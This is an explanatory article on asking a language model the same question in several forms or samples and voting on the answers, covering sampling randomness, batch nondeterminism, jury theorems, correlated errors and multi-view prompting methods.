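# Asking a language model the same question in several ways and taking the consensus: when agreement helps and when it misleads

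## Why the same question gets different answers

Multi-view prompting is a way of getting more dependable answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The user asks one question in several equivalent forms, perhaps reworded or with the answer options reordered, and keeps the consensus answer. In a simpler, related method called self-consistency, the user asks the identical question many times and keeps the most common answer. People use both methods because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a single answer doesn't show how likely a different one was.

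How useful agreement is depends on why the answers differ. Some of the variation comes from chance as the model writes, so the same prompt (the whole text the model receives) can lead to different answers on different runs. The rest comes from differences between prompts, because details that do not change a question's meaning can still change the answer.

### Chance and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

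Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, work through a toy customer-support assistant with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. A small $T$ stretches the gaps between the scores, and a large one shrinks them, as the rounded percentages show:

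| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

A sampling decoder draws each token at random in proportion to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the toy assistant looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs on the same input and does something else in the rest. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so two runs that differ at one word can reach different conclusions a page later. The formula has no value at $T = 0$, so software usually handles a temperature of zero by taking the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

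Most users of the strongest models can no longer set the temperature to zero, the obvious remedy for varying answers. These are reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons, and two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, cannot run with reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature that requests to that slightly older model may set.

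### What remains at temperature zero

Even greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, often gives different text for the same question on a shared server because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, whereas $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the chips split up their sums. Batch size changes with traffic, so the scores behind one person's answer depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

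Thinking Machines measured this effect by sending a large open model (Qwen3-235B) the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

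Both birthplaces are right, which is fairly typical, since rounding can change a token only where the model had almost no preference. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over 32,640 token choices, once with each text alone and once in batches of 32. Batching changed the top token 62 times, always among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. *MarginGate* (2026) makes the output repeatable by rechecking only the steps with close scores, which are 18.56% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B.

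For a question with a one-word answer, batching matters only when two answers are nearly tied. It is more likely to change a long chain of reasoning, where rounding has thousands of chances to tip a close choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding shifts the probabilities themselves, so it may also affect answers at higher temperatures, though the random draw probably has a much larger effect there. Products built around a model bring in other changes, such as a web search that returns new pages or a silent update of the model, so asking again doesn't really repeat the same question.

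### Wording, layout and order

Suppose a shop wants to sort its mail, and a customer writes, "The kettle came a day early, but the lid won't close." The right label is *product*, but *delivery* is a plausible mistake. The table shows three ways of asking for the label, with invented probabilities for each answer.

| Form | What the model receives | product | delivery | billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
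| Plain | "Is this message about delivery, the product or billing?", then the message | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reworded | "What made this customer write to us? Answer delivery, product or billing.", then the message | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Lettered | The message, then the plain question with the options as a list: (a) billing, (b) product, (c) delivery | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A person would treat the three forms as the same question. If the plain form is asked ten times at temperature 1, about seven of the answers will be *product*, and the variation between runs comes from random sampling. Greedy decoding removes that variation, except in rare near-ties, so the plain form returns *product* every time. However, the reworded form returns *delivery* every time. The two forms still disagree because the model assigns different probabilities to the answers depending on the wording.

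Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, tested the effect of wording by itself. They took 200 opinion questions, had people validate five paraphrases of each, and put them to five models under deterministic settings, allowing only Yes, No or Neither as answers. Answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B changed more with phrasing, while those from DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed least. All of these models are now old. Because opinion questions have no answer key, the experiment measures how much wording changes an answer but can't show whether the change makes it more accurate.

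A *view* is one form of a question put to the model: a paraphrase, a template, an order of options or examples, a role the model should play, or a part of the input. The table contains three views of one question. The *consensus* is the single answer that a rule derives from the answers to several views or from several samples. With greedy decoding, the model answers *product*, *delivery* and *product* to the three views, and a simple count gives *product* as the consensus. *Instability* is the rate at which the final answer changes between runs or between equivalent views, whether or not that answer is correct.

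A *majority* is more than half of the votes, and a *plurality* is the largest share, however small. If four of ten samples answer *product*, three answer *delivery* and three answer *billing*, *product* has a plurality but no answer has a majority. Many papers, including the original self-consistency paper, use "majority vote" for a rule that returns the plurality answer.

### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds on chain-of-thought prompting. In this method, the prompt includes a few worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, so that the model writes out its own steps before answering.

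1. Write one chain-of-thought prompt and add the question. For arithmetic the prompt held eight worked examples, written by hand.
2. Sample many complete outputs from that prompt, 40 in the main experiments, at a temperature above zero (0.7 for Google's PaLM model).
3. Extract the final answer from each output. For arithmetic, a small program looks for the phrase "The answer is" and takes the first number after it.
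4. Discard the reasoning and return the answer that occurs most often, $\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, where $a_i$ is the answer from output $i$ and $m$ the number of outputs.

In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bicycle trip, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled output computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the last stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. The method depends on the hypothesis that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones.

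On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the largest PaLM model scored 56.5% with a single greedy answer and 74.4% with self-consistency over 40 samples. The gain was large enough to make the method a standard tool, but it took 40 calls to the model instead of one, and today's models solve such problems far more reliably. Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten samples, which usually captured most of the improvement.

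Self-consistency samples several answers to the same prompt, while multi-view prompting asks the question in different forms. A user can do both by sampling each form several times, but the two kinds of repetition test different things. In the kettle example, someone who uses only the reworded form and samples it 40 times will find *delivery* ahead more often than not, and with 4,000 samples it will win almost always. Extra samples bring the count closer to the model's probabilities for that one prompt, and here the wrong label is the more probable one. Asking in all three forms exposes the disagreement, and the vote comes out right in this case, but it would come out wrong if two of the three forms were misleading.

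Wang and colleagues also tried varying the prompt on another Google model, LaMDA. A single greedy answer solved 17.1% of the GSM8K problems. Voting over three differently written sets of worked examples raised this to 18.6%, and voting over 40 random orderings of the same examples raised it to 19.2%. Self-consistency with 40 samples reached 27.7%. Sampling did much better, but the comparison favored it. The first prompt-based vote used only three prompts, and the second only reordered eight examples, which is a very mild change. Both also used greedy decoding, which limited how much the reasoning could vary.

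### Stable and wrong

Neither repeated runs nor paraphrases measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues give another example, the question of whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. Their model's greedy answer was yes, but Albany, New York is larger. Sampling produced the right answer because at least some of the draws recalled New York. A model that had firmly learned the wrong fact would answer yes on every run and to every paraphrase, so its consensus would be unanimous and its instability zero, even though every answer was wrong.

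In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts (school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions) to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and sampled each of the 520 pairs of prompt and model five times at temperature 0.7. In 99 pairs the five answers were not all the same, and the most common answer was wrong in 61 of them (61.6%). In the other 421 pairs all five answers agreed, and only 40 of those (9.5%) were wrong. Disagreement was thus a useful warning, even though the most common answer was still right in 38 of the unstable cases. Agreement was much less reliable than the 9.5% suggests, because the most common answer was wrong in 101 pairs overall, and any rule that trusts unanimous answers would have accepted 40 of those errors.

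## What a vote can correct and what it cannot

Voting corrects occasional errors, such as when a model gets one call out of five wrong and the other four outvote it. It helps much less when the calls fail for the same reason, and it makes results worse when the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Small worked examples can show how large each effect is.

### Independent votes

The oldest result is a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, about groups choosing between two verdicts. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that jurors vote independently, so one juror's mistake makes nobody else's more likely, and that every juror has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Among juries with an odd number of members, a larger jury is then more likely to have a right majority than a smaller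 one, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows.

To apply this to a language model, take a yes/no question and suppose that each of $N$ votes is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of a right majority adds up all the cases in which more than half of the votes are right:

$$P_N(p) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With five views and $p = 0.7$, exactly three are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360, and all five with probability 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the vote is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single view. With $p = 0.4$, the vote is right only 32% of the time.

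| Number of votes | Right majority if each vote is right 70% of the time | Right majority if each vote is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

On a yes/no question, then, a vote exaggerates whichever way the single answers already lean. At exactly $p = 0.5$ it changes nothing.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with well under half of the votes. Suppose each of five votes is right with probability 0.4. If all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer needs three votes to win, which happens 32% of the time. If the wrong votes all go to different answers, the right answer needs only two, which happens with probability $1 - 0.6^5 - 5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^4 = 0.66$. The accuracy per call is the same in both cases, but the vote is right about twice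 as often when the wrong answers differ. *Error concentration* is the extent to which the wrong votes on a question go to the same wrong answer, and for open-ended questions it matters about as much as accuracy does.

List and Goodin (2001) proved the general version in *Epistemic Democracy*. If each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is the most likely plurality winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as independent voters are added. When voters choose among four options with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is right, it wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters and 77% with 51. When there are three options with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the nearest rival is closer, and 51 voters pick the right option only about 60% of the time.

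### The limit of repeating one prompt

Samples from one prompt fit the independence condition quite well, since each is a fresh draw from the same distribution of answers. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats self-consistency as a way of estimating that distribution, so the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give to that prompt.

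Voting favors the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this for a right answer and one wrong answer. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one tends to 1 if the right answer is more likely, to 0 if it is less likely, and to one half if the two are equally likely.

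How quickly the vote settles depends on the gap between the two leading answers. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a guarantee for a model whose answers have probabilities $p_1 > p_2 \ge p_3 \ge \dots$:

$$\Pr(\text{the vote returns answer 1}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

In the lettered form of the previous section's kettle message, *product* had probability 0.80, *delivery* 0.15 and *billing* 0.05, and the formula guarantees that a vote over 13 samples returns *product* at least 95% of the time. In the reworded form, the wrong label, *delivery*, led *product* by 0.50 to 0.45, and the same guarantee for *delivery* takes about 2,300 samples. The formula is cautious, and a direct approximation suggests that about 1,000 are enough. As a rule of thumb, halving the gap between the leading answers quadruples the number of samples needed, which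 also follows from the bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026).

A user sees only the counts, not the probabilities behind them, so a lead may be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest trusting the leader once its share of $N$ samples exceeds the runner-up's by $1.16/\sqrt{N}$, or 18 percentage points for 40 samples. This threshold looks too lenient because their derivation treats the two counts as independent. When the samples contain only two answers, each vote for one is a vote the other didn't get. Two equally likely answers would produce a lead of that size in about 27% of runs with 40 samples. Replacing 1.16 with 1.64 corrects for this and raises the required lead to 26 points.

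Self-consistency can beat greedy decoding, but it has no advantage on a one-token answer if there are enough samples, because the vote then returns the most likely token, which greedy decoding also picks. Temperature doesn't change the winner, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

The two methods can give different answers when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose the model can begin its solution to Henry's bicycle problem in three ways. One opening has probability 0.4 and leads to the wrong answer, 40. The other two have probability 0.3 each and both lead to the correct answer, 25. Greedy decoding takes the most likely opening and answers 40. Sampling answers 25 in 60% of runs, because the probabilities of the two openings that lead there add up.

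Temperature can change which answer wins the vote, because it changes how often the model tries each route. On school and competition mathematics, Li and colleagues found that single samples from a range of open models became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the vote over a very large number of samples became more accurate, often up to a temperature of about 1. With few samples, a lower temperature did better because the answers were less spread out, so it took fewer samples to identify the most common one.

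### The limit of pooling several prompts

When the votes come from several prompts, they settle on the most likely answer of the mixture. If prompt $i$ gives answer $a$ with probability $p_i(a)$ and supplies a fraction $w_i$ of the votes, the mixture gives $a$ with probability

$$p_w(a) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(a)$$

and a large enough vote returns the answer for which this is highest. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, work out this limit for votes pooled from several models, and the arithmetic is the same for several views put to one model. In the kettle example, equal shares from the three forms give *product* an average of 0.65, *delivery* 0.30 and *billing* 0.05. The pooled vote overrules the misleading wording.

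Whether that happens depends on the other prompts. Here are two sets of three prompts for a yes/no question, with each prompt called the same number of times.

| Probability that each prompt is right | Average | Right majority with one call to each | Result with very many calls to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.57 | 62% | Right |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.47 | 40% | Wrong |

In the top row, pooling helps a user who would otherwise have picked the third prompt, sampled it many times, and settled firmly on a wrong answer. Even there, the first prompt alone is right 90% of the time with a single call, compared with 62% for the three-call vote. In the bottom row, a user who happened to pick the first prompt would have done far better to stay with it, because the two poor prompts drag the average below one half. Pooling protects a user who can't tell which prompt is the good one, but only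 if the right answer is the most common one on average across the prompts.

The result of taking many samples also depends on how the votes are counted. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three prompts produce the right one with probability 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. The average is 0.6, so a majority vote over many samples pooled equally from the three prompts gives the right answer. If each prompt's most common answer counts as one vote instead, the wrong answer wins two to one, because this rule ignores the size of each prompt's majority, which is 90% for the first and only 55% for the others.

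If the right answer is the most likely one under every prompt, it is also the most likely one in the mixture, whatever the weights, because it leads in every term of the sum. If every prompt favors a wrong answer to a yes/no question, the mixture must be wrong too, because the right answer's probability is below one half under each prompt and therefore on average. With three or more possible answers, the mixture can still be right, provided the prompts favor different wrong answers.

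Zhang and Amini (2026), in *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling*, found what looks like a real case, using two models instead of two prompts. They sampled each model 25 times on a question from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which asks how many paths across an 8 × 8 grid change direction exactly four times. The answer is 294. Gemma 3 12B gave 1225 six times and 294 five times, while Llama 4 Maverick gave 810 thirteen times and 294 eleven times. Each model's most common answer was wrong, but 294 had 16 of the 50 pooled votes, ahead of 810 with 14 and 1225 with 6. The mechanism is sound, but a two-vote lead could easily be chance. Zhang and Amini also chose the question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often pooling corrects such errors.

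### Borderline questions

Many users turn to voting because they want the same input to give the same output every time, whether or not they can check it. Suppose the model gives one of two answers, the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Two separate runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, because either run can give the first answer while the other gives the second. This probability is highest at $p = 0.5$, where two runs disagree half of the time.

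If each run is instead a majority vote of five independent calls, then at $p = 0.7$ the majority gives the likelier answer with probability 0.837. The chance that two such majorities disagree is $2 \times 0.837 \times 0.163 = 0.27$, down from 0.42 for single calls. At $p = 0.52$ the majority gives the likelier answer with probability 0.537, and the disagreement rate falls only from 0.499 to 0.497. Reducing it to 0.27 would take about 600 votes per decision.

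Voting therefore helps some inputs more than others. Suppose 90% of messages are clear, with $p = 0.99$, and 10% are borderline, with $p = 0.52$. Two single runs disagree on 6.8% of messages, and two five-vote majorities disagree on 5.0%. Nearly all of the remaining disagreement is on the borderline messages, about half of which still get a different label when the five-vote majority is repeated. For a message that sits between two labels, a rule that settles such cases in advance, or a third label, will improve consistency more than extra calls.

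Voting can make answers more stable but less accurate. If the likelier answer at $p = 0.7$ is wrong, a five-vote majority still cuts disagreement from 0.42 to 0.27, but the share of right answers falls from 30% to 16%.

### Correlated votes

So far every vote on a given question has been an independent draw. But a user usually wants to know how often the majority vote is right over many questions, and there the votes are rarely independent, because some questions are harder for the model than others. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. The first has a 70% chance of being right on every question, so taking the majority of five votes raises its accuracy to 84%. The second always gives the same answer to a given question, and that answer is right on 70% of questions, so its accuracy stays at 70% no matter how many votes are taken. *Correlated errors* are errors that occur together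 on the same questions more often than independent errors would, and the second model's errors are perfectly correlated.

Voters can make the same mistake without influencing one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. If the public figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong. Asking a language model the same question in several ways has a similar problem. Separate calls don't see each other's answers, but they go to the same model, with the same training and the same gaps in its knowledge.

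Votes become independent if we consider only questions with the same shared circumstances, but then Condorcet's other condition, that each voter is more likely right than wrong, fails in circumstances where the evidence misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the tension between independence and competence. Under more realistic conditions, in which voters are competent more often than not, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 1. For two options, the ceiling is the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side. The same ceiling applies to a vote among a model's answers. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on yes/no questions approaches the share of questions on which a single answer is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which it is equally likely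 to be either.

A common way to put a number on dependence starts from the variance of the average vote. Let $X_i$ be 1 if vote $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, let every vote be right with probability $p$, and let every pair of votes have the same correlation $r$. Each vote has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. Adding the $N$ variances and the $N(N-1)$ covariances and dividing by $N^2$ gives

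$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr)$$

Independent votes would have variance $p(1-p)/N$. The correlated votes therefore average out as well as a smaller number of independent ones would, namely

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

This is the effective number of votes, a formula from survey statistics. At $r = 0.3$, eight votes count as $8/3.1 \approx 2.6$. A hundred count as 3.26, and no number of votes can count as more than $1/r$, or about 3.33. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine different models judging short texts and got about 2.2 effective votes.

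The effective number of votes describes how much the share of right votes varies, but it doesn't give the probability that the majority is right. For that purpose, eight votes at $r = 0.3$ can't be treated as a jury of two or three independent members. The probability depends on how the errors are spread over the questions, and very different spreads can have the same accuracy and correlation. In each of the three invented cases below, a single vote is wrong 20% of the time and any two votes have correlation 0.3, so the effective number for nine votes is 2.6.

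| How the errors spread over yes/no questions | Nine-vote majority wrong | Majority of very many votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On 5 of every 11 questions each vote errs 44% of the time, and on the other 6 no vote errs | 16% | 0% |
| On 30% of questions all votes copy one draw that is wrong 20% of the time, and on the rest each vote errs independently 20% of the time | 7% | 6% |
| On 3 of every 13 questions each vote errs 60% of the time, and on the other 10 each errs 8% of the time | 17% | 23% |

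In the top row, the correct answer is the most likely one for every question, so enough votes remove every error. In the bottom row, a wrong answer is the most likely one for some questions, and a very large vote is less accurate than a single call. Accuracy and correlation alone are not enough to distinguish the three cases.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, proved how far the two numbers do narrow things down. If a vote errs with probability $\varepsilon$ below one half and the correlation is $r$, the error that remains after very many votes is at most

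$$\frac{r\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{r\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + (\tfrac12 - \varepsilon)^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $r = 0.3$ this is 35%, so the user learns only that the remaining error is between zero and about a third. The bound is more useful for accurate models. In their example, with a 5.5% error rate and a correlation of 0.12, it is 3.1%. They point out that it is also pessimistic for open-ended questions, because it counts all wrong answers as votes for the same side, even when those answers differ from one another.

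Weighting the votes better doesn't remove the errors that voters share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a statistical model in which each voter's error depends partly on a hidden factor common to all voters, such as the difficulty of the question, and partly on the voter's own noise. In this model, even the best possible decision rule with unlimited voters has an error rate above zero. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the hidden quantities that produce their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the lowest achievable error rate is 6.2%.

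### When every view fails together

The most damaging kind of dependence is a *shared failure*, in which a single source of error, such as a false belief in the model or an ambiguity in the question, affects all the views at once. A simplified example shows how far agreement can be trusted. Suppose we use nine views to answer yes/no questions. On 10% of the questions, a shared failure occurs and all nine are wrong. On the other 90%, each view is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others.

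A single view is wrong with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. On a question without a shared failure, the majority of nine views is wrong only 2.0% of the time, so the vote is wrong overall with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0196 = 0.118$. Voting cuts the error from 28% to about 12%. Adding more views can lower it by less than two more points, because the vote is still wrong on the 10% of questions with a shared failure.

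The unanimous verdicts are much worse than that average. Out of 1,000 questions:

| Verdict | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 121 | 100 | 45% |
| Split | 761 | 18 | 2% |

The 121 are questions without a shared failure that all nine views happened to get right, which has probability $0.8^9 = 0.134$ on each of 900 questions. Nine independent errors on the same question have a probability of about one in two million, so practically all of the 100 unanimous errors are shared failures. A user who accepted unanimous verdicts and had a person check the split ones would be checking the more reliable group.

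Adding views makes a unanimous verdict less reliable. With 25 views in the same model, all of them are right on only about 3 of the 900 ordinary questions, but they still all agree on the wrong answer for the 100 shared failures. About 97% of unanimous verdicts are therefore wrong. When each view independently errs a fifth of the time, complete agreement among many views is a reason to suspect a shared failure.

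The reliability of unanimous verdicts depends heavily on how complete the shared failure is. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) modeled a case in which some views can still be right during a shared failure. They also used nine binary votes, an ordinary error rate of 20% and a shared failure on 10% of questions. The table compares two of their cases with the one above. The figures for split verdicts follow from the same model.

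| Chance that each view errs during a shared failure | All verdicts wrong | Unanimous verdicts wrong | Split verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 24.3% | 9.4% |
| 100% | 11.8% | 45.3% | 2.3% |

The overall error rate barely changes from row to row of the table, but the risk of a unanimous verdict relative to a split one changes greatly. A developer who knows only that voting brought the error rate to about 12% can't tell whether a unanimous verdict is slightly safer than a split one or twenty times as risky.

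The harshest assumption behind these figures is that every ordinary question is equally hard. Real sets of questions contain many that a language model almost never gets wrong, and those produce a lot of correct agreement. If half of the questions are so easy that all nine views are always right, and the other half follow the model with complete shared failures, only 8% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Even with no easy questions, lowering the rate of shared failure from 10% to 1% reduces the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong from 45% to 7%.

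The model also leaves out questions on which the views scatter but lean toward a wrong answer. These probably explain why divided answers were riskier in the experiment by Arana and colleagues. Both patterns can occur in the same system, since votes divide on questions where the language model has low confidence, and its high-confidence errors end up among the unanimous verdicts. The counts can't separate those errors from easy questions, because both can produce nine matching votes. Someone has to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts against answers obtained in another way to find out how many are shared failures.

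## Choosing the views

Combining several views can correct mistakes only if the views are wrong on different questions. To vary the mistakes, a user asks the same question each time but changes something that could affect the model's answer even though it shouldn't, such as the wording.

### What each kind of view can expose

| Kind of view | What changes | Source of error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
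| Paraphrase or back-translation | The words of the question | A phrase that pulls the model toward one answer |
| Template or output format | The layout of the prompt, or the form of the answer | Dependence on layout, and answers that other software misreads |
| Input order | The order of options, worked examples, table columns or items to rank | A preference for certain positions |
| Output order | The order in which the model writes the parts of its answer | An early mistake that carries over into later parts |
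| Targeted prompts | The kind of mistake each prompt asks about | Mistakes that a general prompt misses |

Back-translation paraphrases a question automatically by translating it into another language and back, which usually changes some of the words. Paraphrases keep the options in the same order, so a model that favors the first option on a list will probably favor it in every paraphrase. A user who suspects this has to reorder the options.

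In the lettered form of the kettle question, the options were (a) billing, (b) product and (c) delivery. Rotating the list gives three views in which each label appears once in each position, so a model's preference for the first position favors a different label in each view. The vote has to count labels, not letters, because (b) stands for a different label in each view.

Changing the output format can expose errors in the program that reads the model's answers. A program that expects a letter at the start of the reply will miss "The answer is (b)", and the user will see a disagreement even if every reply chose (b).

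Targeted prompts ask different questions. For an invoice, one prompt might ask only about the arithmetic and another about the dates. People also check mathematical proofs this way. A majority vote makes no sense for targeted prompts, because a date can be wrong even if the arithmetic check turns up no errors. Another kind of view contains only part of the input, which can help when someone has planted misleading text in the input.

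Changing one thing at a time makes a disagreement easier to explain. If a view changes the wording, layout and option order together, and the answer differs, the user can't tell which change was responsible. When the only aim is a more accurate vote, combining several kinds of change is fine and may make the same mistake less likely to appear in several views.

### Multi-view Prompting

The name comes from *MvP* (Multi-view Prompting; Gou, Guo and Yang, 2023), a method for the narrow task of extracting opinions from reviews as four-part records called tuples. For "I love the sushi badly!" the tuple contains the thing reviewed ("sushi"), its category (food quality), the opinion word ("love") and the sentiment (positive). A language model writes these parts one after another, and each depends on the parts before it, so an early mistake can cause errors in the later ones. The four parts can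 be written in 24 orders, and each order is a view.

1. **Mark the order.** Each part has a one-letter marker: A for the thing reviewed (the aspect), C for category, O for opinion and S for sentiment. Adding the markers O, A, C, S after the review tells the model to write the opinion word first, then the aspect, the category and the sentiment.
2. **Score the orders.** Gou and colleagues wrote the correct tuples for every training sentence in each of the 24 orders. They then computed how probable each version was under T5, a small language model from Google, before any training on the task. The score of order $p$ is the average over the training set $D$:

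$$S_p = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y) \in D} P(y_p \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a sentence and $y_p$ is its correct tuples written in order $p$. The highest-scoring orders become the views, 15 for four-part tuples in the main experiment and 5 for three-part tuples.

3. **Train on all the chosen orders.** T5 sees every training sentence once per order, with the matching markers.
4. **Vote on tuples.** For a new review, the trained model runs once per order. A tuple goes into the final answer if it appears in at least half of the outputs.

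The vote applies to each tuple separately, so one review can yield several. One review praised a restaurant's "extensive wine list" and "an ambiance you won't forget". All 15 views produced the tuple about the ambiance, 10 produced the one about the wine list, and 5 wrongly attached "extensive" to the restaurant. With a threshold of 7.5 votes, the two correct tuples were kept and the wrong one was dropped. Voting did not help on a laptop review where the model confused two similar categories, the display in general and the quality of the display.

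Gou and colleagues measured the gain with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses or invents tuples. Their method averaged 63.09 over ten datasets, compared with 61.19 for models trained on one randomly chosen order and 61.86 for the best rule for choosing a single order.

Voting accounts for only part of this gain. On one of the restaurant datasets, a model trained on a single random order scored 48.32. Picking one output at random from the model trained on many orders gave 49.84, and voting over its outputs gave 51.04. More than half of the improvement came from training on many orders, which someone who only prompts a chat model can't do.

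Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Is All You Need*, adapted the method to that situation with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. They ran all 24 orders (6 for three-part tuples) at temperature zero and kept the five outputs in which the model was most confident. They measured confidence by the average entropy of the token probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. To be accepted, a tuple had to appear in at least three of the five outputs.

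They compared this with a single order and with self-consistency as used in *Do we still need Human Annotators?* (2025), which samples one order five times and also keeps tuples that appear at least three times. On four-part tuples from restaurant reviews, with 100 worked examples in the prompt, the single order scored 56.36, self-consistency 58.31 and the multi-view method 60.61. The multi-view method was ahead in most settings with worked examples, but none of the differences between methods was statistically significant. It also used 24 calls to self-consistency's 5, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of varied orders from that of extra calls.

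### Shuffling what the model reads

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, shuffled the input instead. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on about three million synthetic tables, receives a table of labeled rows and predicts the labels of new ones. To reduce the effect of row order, they build five variants of the prompt with the labeled rows in different orders. For each new row they read off the probability of every possible label in each variant, add the five probabilities, and return the label with the largest sum:

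$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i(y)$$

As with pooled samples, one variant that produces a high-confidence answer can outweigh two that produce low-confidence answers. The method also allows shuffling the columns, but the experiments shuffled only the labeled rows.

Dong and colleagues report that reordering the labeled rows leaves the model's performance unchanged on average. Individual predictions can still change, and voting across the five variants could help with those. Their main results don't separate the effect of the sum from that of the training.

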